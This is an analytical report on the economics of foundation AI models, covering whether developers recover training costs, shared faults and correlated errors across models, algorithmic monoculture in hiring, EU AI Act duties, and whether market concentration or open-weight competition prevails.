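How fast a model loses customers can decide whether it pays for itself. Suppose a model's final training run costs $225 million, a tenth of the $2.25 billion its developer spends on research computing for the model. In its first quarter on sale, the model earns $1 billion more than it costs to run. If that surplus then shrinks by 25% each quarter, the model recovers its cost before the end of its third quarter and eventually earns a total surplus of $4 billion. If the surplus halves each quarter, the total never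 exceeds $2 billion, and the developer loses money.

Some of what the $2.25 billion buys remains useful after the model is replaced, though. Researchers keep what they learned from their experiments, and engineers can reuse the training software and data for the next model. Charging the full amount to one model therefore overstates its cost. The company has to judge how much of the spending to assign to later models, and it can make each model look profitable or unprofitable by changing that share.

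### Whether revenue repays each generation

Developers do not publish revenue and research costs for each model, so outsiders have to compare them for whole companies. Epoch AI has divided the expenses of three developers into categories:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
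| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | (included above) | 27% | 15% |
| Revenue as a share of expenses | 46% | 17% | 9% |

The figures for the Chinese companies come from their share prospectuses. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. All three companies spent at least twice as much as they earned, so investors paid much of the cost of the shared models that customers used.

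A developer can lose money in a given year even if its models are profitable. This year's revenue comes from models that it largely paid for last year, while this year's research spending goes toward models it has yet to sell. When spending quadruples every year, the next generation can cost more than a profitable current one earns.

Comparing Anthropic's 2025 development costs with its income in early 2026 partly corrects for this. The growth rates that Nolan reports imply revenue of about $16.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting less than $3 billion for serving customers leaves more than $13 billion. That is almost twice what Anthropic spent on development in 2025, which was about $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else apart from inference.

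The comparison is rough, because some of the models on sale in early 2026 also required research in 2026, and some of the $13 billion went to sales and administration. But the margin is large enough that Anthropic very probably did recover the cost of that generation from its customers. MiniMax and Z.ai would need to grow much faster to do the same, since their 2025 revenue did not even cover their R&D computing. These differences affect how many companies can keep pretraining their own models.

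Anthropic's more recent results are close to break-even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing and partly on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. If the short-term computing had cost 12% less, there would have been no operating loss. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Nolan explains that most of it was an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic's convertible notes had risen in value. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the net loss mostly to computing, but that cannot be right, because the operating loss already includes computing costs.

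Future generations of models will have to earn far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and the companies that build these centres want long contracts before committing that much. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in total, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its suppliers carry some of the risk. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease of its chips if Anthropic cannot pay.

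Customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, so the company's margins would shrink if demand slowed. Rubio-Licht reports that about $448 billion of the commitments fall before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, after growing twelvefold in a year. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit would cover the gap for almost four years, not counting staff pay.

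## Faults passed from the shared model to everything built on it

Applications that share a model also share its faults. Homogenization is the reliance of many applications on the same few models. Stanford HAI noted in 2021 that it lets developers improve all of these applications by concentrating their work on reliability and bias in a few models, but also makes each of those models a single point of failure.

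Suppose that 10,000 applications use a model that sometimes confuses days and months in European dates. If each builder spends $5,000 working around the fault, the total is $50 million. If the developer instead corrects the model for $1 million and each builder spends $2,000 checking that its application still works, the total falls to $21 million, of which builders still pay $20 million.

A repair to the shared model automatically reaches only the applications that use it on the developer's servers. A builder that runs a downloaded copy has to install the new weights and usually retrain any LoRA additions. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a reply to the 2021 Stanford report, Steinhardt argues that homogenization also slows correction, because developers cannot easily replace the enormous collections of text and images used to train their models. At the time, even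 known faults such as harmful stereotypes had not been fixed.

### Inherited defects, shared mistakes and outages

An inherited defect starts in the pretrained model and survives adaptation. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) report a harmless habit that persisted in this way. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 985 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked the model for 100 metaphors about time, it compared time to a river in 48 of them and never used the sandwich comparison. None of the metaphors they had added involved a river, so the preference almost certainly came from pretraining. A bias against a group of people, or a weakness that lets attackers override a model's instructions, could pass to applications in the same way, though the study tested neither.

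Products built on different models can also make the same mistakes, perhaps because developers train on much of the same public text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

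An outage can stop many products at once even if the model has no defect. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours after engineers installed monitoring software that overloaded the system managing its servers. The failure affected other companies' applications as well as ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports a similar warning that losing one dominant recruitment vendor could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers. If a developer withdraws a model permanently, the companies building on it usually get notice, but they all have to switch to another model. A second developer's model is a good backup during an outage, but it protects less against mistakes that both models make.

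### How a better tool can leave every firm worse off

A shared tool can make decisions worse overall even when it works as intended and is more accurate than what it replaces. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants. Maya is outstanding, and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks Maya first 60% of the time and last otherwise, independently of the other firm's recruiter. A vendor's tool ranks her first 80% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

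If both firms rely on their recruiters, they miss Maya only when both recruiters rank her last, which happens 16% of the time. One of the firms hires her the other 84% of the time, so each has a 42% chance of hiring her. If both use the tool, a single mistake ranks her last at both firms, so the chance that one of them hires her is only 80%, or 40% for each.

| Chance that a firm hires Maya | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the tool |
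|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| The firm uses the tool | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the tool, whether its competitor goes without it (56% against 42%) or uses it too (40% against 36%). So both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had (40% against 42%). They lose out because the tool is only moderately better than the recruiters. If it ranked Maya first 90% of the time, each firm's chance would be 45%, and both would gain.

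Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that such a tool exists for any level of human accuracy if the rankings meet two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice. This makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that chooses second. The other condition is that the second firm does better on average when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm.

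The proof starts at the accuracy where a firm whose competitor already uses the tool neither gains nor loses by adopting it too. In the example this is 75%, where the firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring Maya whether or not it adopts the tool, down from 42% before its competitor adopted it. A slightly more accurate tool gives both firms a reason to adopt it, but each firm's chance of hiring Maya stays below 42%.

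The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are mostly small. With two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4% in one case. With three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one standard model of ranking errors, the effect disappears. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it analyses. Builders who adapt the same foundation model differently would get somewhat different rankings, which should weaken the effect further.

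### People rejected by every employer

Small average losses for firms can hide large losses for particular applicants. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong anyone. Suppose a screening program marks down an applicant because of the layout of their CV. The applicant can try elsewhere if only one employer uses the program, but if every employer uses it, or uses different programs based on the same data, the layout can exclude them from a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman consider this exclusion a moral problem even if the people excluded do not share a race, sex or other social group.

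In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared ranking does not reduce the number of jobs. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left without work under any system. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations of two independent rankings, so the chance is one in three either way. An applicant who narrowly misses one job may get the next, because the person the first firm hired is no longer competing for it.

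This reply is strong when the number of places is fixed, but Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Lenders often work more like that, since they can approve one borrower without refusing another. Hedden and Raghavan also count jobs rather than interviews, because they doubt that passing the first screening is worth much to someone who is not hired.

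In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used real CVs to simulate hiring by 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75 to the power 20) expected if each firm had picked applicants independently at random. But when each firm hired one person and applicants could choose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers.

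*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated rejection in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. The company pymetrics had screened all of them using applicants' performance in online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected for all four at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. A more careful baseline using each position's own rejection rate also predicted fewer people rejected for every position than the researchers found.

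Some of those people may have been poor candidates for all the jobs they chose. When the researchers had 495 of the company's models assess 939 applicants, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

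This study provides the best evidence so far of people being rejected everywhere, but it does not concern a shared pretrained model. The company trained a separate classifier for each client, using at least 50 of that client's employees as examples. Most of the similarity presumably came from the company's methods and from game results it reused for up to 330 days. The researchers also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 108 large American firms appeared to decide independently. That experiment used invented CVs designed to be equally appealing, which would itself make repeated rejection less common.

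### How often language models make the same mistakes

Choosing models from different developers may not prevent shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models tested on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be the same.

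Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pairs. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

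Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With n = 3 judges and ρ = 0.56, the effective number of judges is 1.4, so agreement among the three is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. Adding weaker models that make different errors raises the effective number but does not always improve the answer. A mix of 11 strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

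Average correlations between models can also understate how often every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Even choosing the best of the 67 answers every time would give at most 94.8% accuracy. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 cases (the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%), and any mistakes in the answer key would make it too high.

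The same problem appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites research by Patel and colleagues which found that the written outputs of different models also became more similar between 2023 and 2026.

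Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. The unexplained correlation fell sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But difficulty had to be estimated from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, and it returned as more varied models were added.

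Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by estimating each question's difficulty from a separate group of weaker models. After they adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the errors of six leading models barely changed on one test and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. General difficulty therefore does not explain most of the overlap in their data, though some questions may be hard only for the leading models.

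### Whether adaptation restores diversity

Builders adapt a shared model before using it, which might make their products differ. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model did not always. Outcomes were more alike when builders trained only a small output layer than when they fine-tuned the network.

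Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), a language model simulated 929 participants in an experiment about where guards were posted. It produced only 19 different combinations of beliefs, compared with 340 among real people. After fine-tuning on a small sample of human answers, it produced at least 200.

Models' answers can become more varied while their mistakes stay almost as correlated. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to judge responses, the average correlation between the models' errors fell only from 0.174 to 0.153. They used reinforcement learning on one type of task, so other kinds of training might reduce the correlation more. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often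 doesn't produce this diversity unless someone aims for it.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen habits that a model already has. When Fortier and colleagues added a single example of the model's usual metaphor for a topic, that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. The model adopted an unusual metaphor for time only after they repeated the example five to seven times. A builder can therefore overcome an inherited habit, but only by knowing about it and training against it.

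Asking for variety in the prompt seems to change a model's wording more than its content. According to *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), such prompts made the texts of leading models 28% less similar by one measure. The vocabulary became more varied, but the types of feedback and exercises hardly changed.

### Who can find a fault and who can fix it

Lawyers and economists often recommend assigning responsibility for a harm to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. With a shared model, the knowledge needed to prevent a harm and the ability to act on it belong to different organisations. The developer can change the training data and weights, but it cannot foresee every use. The builder of a hiring tool knows the jobs and applicants involved, but it usually cannot inspect the training data and may not be able to tell whether a bad ranking comes from the model or from its own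 prompt.

The pymetrics data show why a supplier's general tests are not enough. Across all positions, the company recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators may suspect discrimination when this ratio is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. A developer could likewise test a foundation model for bias on average and miss a serious problem in one of its uses.

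Neither the developer of a shared model nor the companies that build on it have enough reason to look for its faults. If a defect costs each of 10,000 builders $500 a year, they lose $5 million in total, but no single builder would spend $20,000 to diagnose it. The developer loses money only if customers complain or leave. The people harmed most may be customers of neither company, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool built on the model. Reporting faults to the developer would help, because one builder's discovery could then protect the rest.

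### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives each party duties that match what it controls. The developer of a general-purpose model is normally its "provider". A company that builds an application on the model becomes the provider of that application, and an organisation that uses the application in its work is a "deployer".

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell builders about its abilities and limits, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
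| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack |
| Provider of a high-risk application, such as a hiring tool | Manage risks, check data quality, test accuracy and make human oversight possible |
| Deployer of a high-risk application | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works |

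The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of free, open-source models below that level do not have to supply the technical documentation, though they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Builders can therefore be guaranteed less information about an open model than about a closed one, even though they can examine the open model's weights.

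A builder that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of one. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set the threshold at the point where the modification uses one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, which would cost about $75 million at the prices used earlier. If the builder cannot find out the original amount, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

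Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes close to these thresholds. Even with an H800 chip running at full speed, a two-hour LoRA run performs about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a four-thousandth of the lowest threshold. Under the rule, small builders don't have to document a model they did not train, but the amount of computing is a crude measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fortier and colleagues gave a model a new favourite metaphor with only a few repeated examples. A builder that introduces a fault this way will usually have duties only as the provider of an application, and those duties are demanding only for high-risk uses.

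The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act allowed the Commission to fine their providers from 2 August 2026. Bommasani and colleagues say the duties on high-risk hiring systems start on the same date. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties to December 2027 at the latest, so the August 2026 date may no longer hold.

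## Whether the cost of pretraining leads to a few dominant firms

If developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, few companies can afford it, and competition among them might eventually leave only one or two. The outcome depends on how the cost compares with what customers will pay, and on how long a leading model stays ahead of cheaper ones.

### When one firm can supply a market most cheaply

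A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two or more could. For two firms that would produce the amounts q₁ and q₂, the condition is:

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

C(q) is the total cost of producing the amount q. Suppose creating a model costs $2 billion and serving the whole market costs another $2 billion, however many firms share the work. One firm would spend $4 billion in total, while two firms, each with its own model, would spend $6 billion.

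If use then grows twentyfold, one firm would spend $42 billion and two would spend $44 billion between them. The market is still a natural monopoly, but having a single firm now saves less than 5% of the total instead of a third. Customers could easily lose more than that if the single firm raised its prices.

The condition for a natural monopoly compares costs and does not predict how many firms will survive. Several firms can coexist in a natural monopoly if customers pay enough to cover the duplicated spending.

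### The case for natural monopoly and the objections to it

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They started from the high fixed cost of computing, data and staff, and cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

One objection is that matching a given model gets cheaper every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They used families of models trained in the same way at different sizes to measure how much capability extra computation adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold a year. At constant chip prices, a run that costs $225 million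 today would cost about $38 million next year and $6 million the year after. But their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year, depending largely on which family of Meta's Llama models they used to measure the effect of computation.

Followers can also save on research, because a leader's published model shows them which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computation.

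Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Both Chinese companies still had to spend most of their research computing on experiments. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. The leader can also copy ideas from its followers, especially if they publish their models. Training on a stronger model's outputs probably narrows the gap more than copying its methods does, but Epoch AI doubts that it can close a tenfold gap in computing power.

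Vipra and Korinek next assumed that a model costs little to run once it exists. They acknowledged that this was harder to judge, since a business may need millions of answers a day. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If two such companies served the same market, they would duplicate the spending on research but not the spending on inference, which grows with use.

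Inference also needs chips, and a leader that has run out of them cannot take on its competitors' customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic was so short of capacity that it agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for an entire data centre and part of another. Such a shortage protects smaller developers for a while, although in this case it also led one of the five largest developers to supply another.

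The third part of the argument was that economies of scope let a company that already sells a model for one purpose enter other markets cheaply. But models are better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their general capability predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better on a test involving images. They consider this weak evidence that the companies aim for different strengths. If customers value those strengths, one company's model will not suit everyone, and the market has room for more than one developer.

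Vipra and Korinek also pointed to shortages of chips, data and experienced researchers. A new company often has to hire researchers from the leading firms, and they will want more money to join a weaker team. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. One bank estimated that Nvidia sold about 98% of the graphics chips used in data centres in early 2024, but alternatives have grown since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

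Data may be less of a barrier. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that developers pretrain mostly on public internet text, which gives none of them a lasting advantage. The valuable private data comes from customers' use of a product, and even that data does not necessarily favour the largest company. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that if each additional batch of data helps much less than the last, a company that is behind can gain more from new data than the leader does.

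The remaining premise was that the first company in a market gains an advantage. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought OpenAI could keep its lead only by continuing to spend heavily on products, marketing and distribution. OpenAI did spend heavily, but its lead in model quality disappeared quickly.

### How the argument changed after 2023

In 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra revised their analysis in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Users comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models, made by OpenAI and Google, would have preferred OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

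The pricing of AI models was described as close to "Bertrand competition", in which firms sell the same product and each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the others. They keep undercutting each other until the price only just covers the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to pay for research. Observers at the time thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

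Fierce competition of this kind is consistent with the natural monopoly argument, because firms that cannot recover their fixed costs eventually have to leave the market, merge or find a subsidy. Korinek and Vipra compare the market with digital platforms in the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. They also point out that one force towards a single winner is much weaker for AI models. A social network is more useful if one's friends have joined it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

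Korinek and Vipra therefore changed their conclusion from a description of the market to a warning about its future. In the journal version (2025), they expect economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration and natural monopolies "in the future". The strength of that push will depend on whether the cost of developing a leading model grows faster than the revenue from selling it.

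### How many developers can cover their costs

Suppose each developer must spend F a year on research and training to stay competitive, and customers together pay M a year more than it costs to serve them. Then at most M/F developers can cover their costs. If F is $10 billion and M is $40 billion, the limit is four.

The real number may be lower. A developer with a tenth of the customers would earn $4 billion of that margin, less than half of what it has to spend. M also shrinks when developers cut prices to win each other's customers. If their models were perfectly interchangeable, M would fall to zero and no developer would recover F. Developers need an advantage that lets them charge more, such as a better model, a speciality, or customers who find switching inconvenient.

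A company with another source of income can stay in the market even if M/F is too low to support it. Meta released its Llama models for free and made its money from advertising. Epoch AI found that leading Chinese AI companies also earn money from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. Such companies can sustain competition for years, but they may also lower M for developers that sell only models.

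A growing market raises M but often doesn't make room for more firms, because F can rise too. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries in six countries. Salt producers gained little by spending more than the cost of a factory, so a larger market could support more of them. Soft-drink companies could win customers by advertising, which became more profitable as the market grew. They therefore spent more on it, and a few companies kept most of the sales even in large countries.

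The same thing could happen with AI if customers reliably move to the best model. An invented example shows the difference:

| Total margin (M) | Developers if each must spend $10 billion | Spending per developer if they compete on quality | Developers at that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 4 | $10 billion | 4 |
| $80 billion | 8 | $20 billion | 4 |
| $160 billion | 16 | $50 billion | 3 |

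Anthropic's accounts for 2026 contain evidence on both sides of this question. In the first half of the year, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers by enough to pay for two research programmes like its own, excluding salaries. In the third quarter, its computing costs rose faster than its revenue for several reasons, including a race for quality.

Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), adds that this escalation is weaker if an industry's products serve separate groups of customers. A company that spends heavily on a better programming model may win few customers who want help with marketing letters. This limit on escalation is less reliable for general-purpose models, since improvements in one skill often carry over to others. But companies that only need to sort complaints still have little reason to pay for a model that can prove theorems.

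### How far behind the open-weight models are

A leading developer can charge a high price only until others offer something as good. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create especially strong competition because many hosting companies can sell access to the same model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay between closed and open-weight models with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its newer Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

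The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By the same method, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Open-weight developers have therefore kept up with a rapidly advancing frontier for more than two years without overtaking it.

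Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its index of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* lists separate results for cybersecurity and for understanding pictures of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests, some with private questions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on a cybersecurity study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

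| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, in The Decoder | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
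| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that open-weight developers do better on tests they can prepare for. A customer's own task is more like a private test, so three months may be too short an estimate for many uses. The figures also exclude models that leading companies keep for themselves, and including those would make the lag longer.

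The length of a developer's lead affects whether it recovers its research costs. Suppose a leading model earns an extra $500 million a month until an open-weight model matches it. A three-month lead would bring in $1.5 billion, and a seven-month lead $3.5 billion. If research on the model cost $2.25 billion, only the longer lead would pay for it. In practice, some customers stay for a while after a cheaper model appears, and the leader may have a better model on sale by then.

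Leaders may therefore dominate some uses and face strong competition in others. AISI regards the cybersecurity lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards, so faster competition would give defenders less time.

### Who has the computing power and the revenue

No single developer had most of the computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much five leading developers used for research, training and inference, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

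| Developer | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, or about 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimated were in operation worldwide. Other companies used the rest for purposes such as running smaller language models, generating images and choosing which posts to show on social media. In principle, a new developer with enough money could therefore rent chips that the leaders did not control.

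That opening may be shrinking. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and these growth rates continued, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks it could keep growing at this pace only if AI sped up the whole economy. Otherwise, the leaders would have to slow down once they had most of the available chips.

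Revenue is more concentrated than capability. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. That is about a thirtieth as much per company, although Moonshot's best model is only months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Some of the difference arises because revenue understates how much people use open-weight models. A company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own chips may pay Moonshot nothing. Customers may also be willing to pay much more for a slightly better model. A bank whose programmers cost $200 an hour has little reason to save a few dollars by using a model that makes more mistakes.

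The leaders can change quickly even when revenue stays concentrated in a few firms. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. By early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter.

### The frontier and the market behind it

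Much of the disagreement about concentration comes from treating AI models as one market. Only a few suppliers offer the best available models, but a company that needs only last year's level of performance can choose from many, including some free models.

Developers keep raising F at the frontier to stay ahead, while better methods reduce F at a fixed level of capability, perhaps sixfold a year. The original GPT-4 had no equal in early 2023, but 16 developers had surpassed it within 20 months. Open-weight developers took about seven months to match GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives GPT-4o a combined score of 95.5 on four tests, compared with 94.1 for DeepSeek V3, released that December. Epoch AI has found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

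Cheaper development does not guarantee that many firms will make money from older capabilities, because the total margin, M, falls as well. Suppose that matching last year's best model costs a developer $1.7 billion, and developers together earn a margin of $10 billion from selling that level of performance. The market could support five developers, but only one if competition reduced the total margin to $3 billion. That developer would still have limited power to raise prices, because open-weight models remain available and higher prices would attract new competitors.

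The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar division, with about four substantial providers of closed models and a far more crowded field of open ones. Closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks much cheaper. Price competition can reach quite close to the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched the model in October at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on the index from the company Artificial Analysis, and only Opus scored higher, at 58.

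This competition depends on companies continuing to publish their best weights. Epoch AI notes that Meta has moved away from open releases, though it plans to offer some eventually, and that Alibaba has shown signs of moving away from them too. Baidu moved toward open releases after DeepSeek's success. If most large developers stopped publishing weights, the models already released would remain available but would soon be far behind newer ones.

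### Competing forecasts

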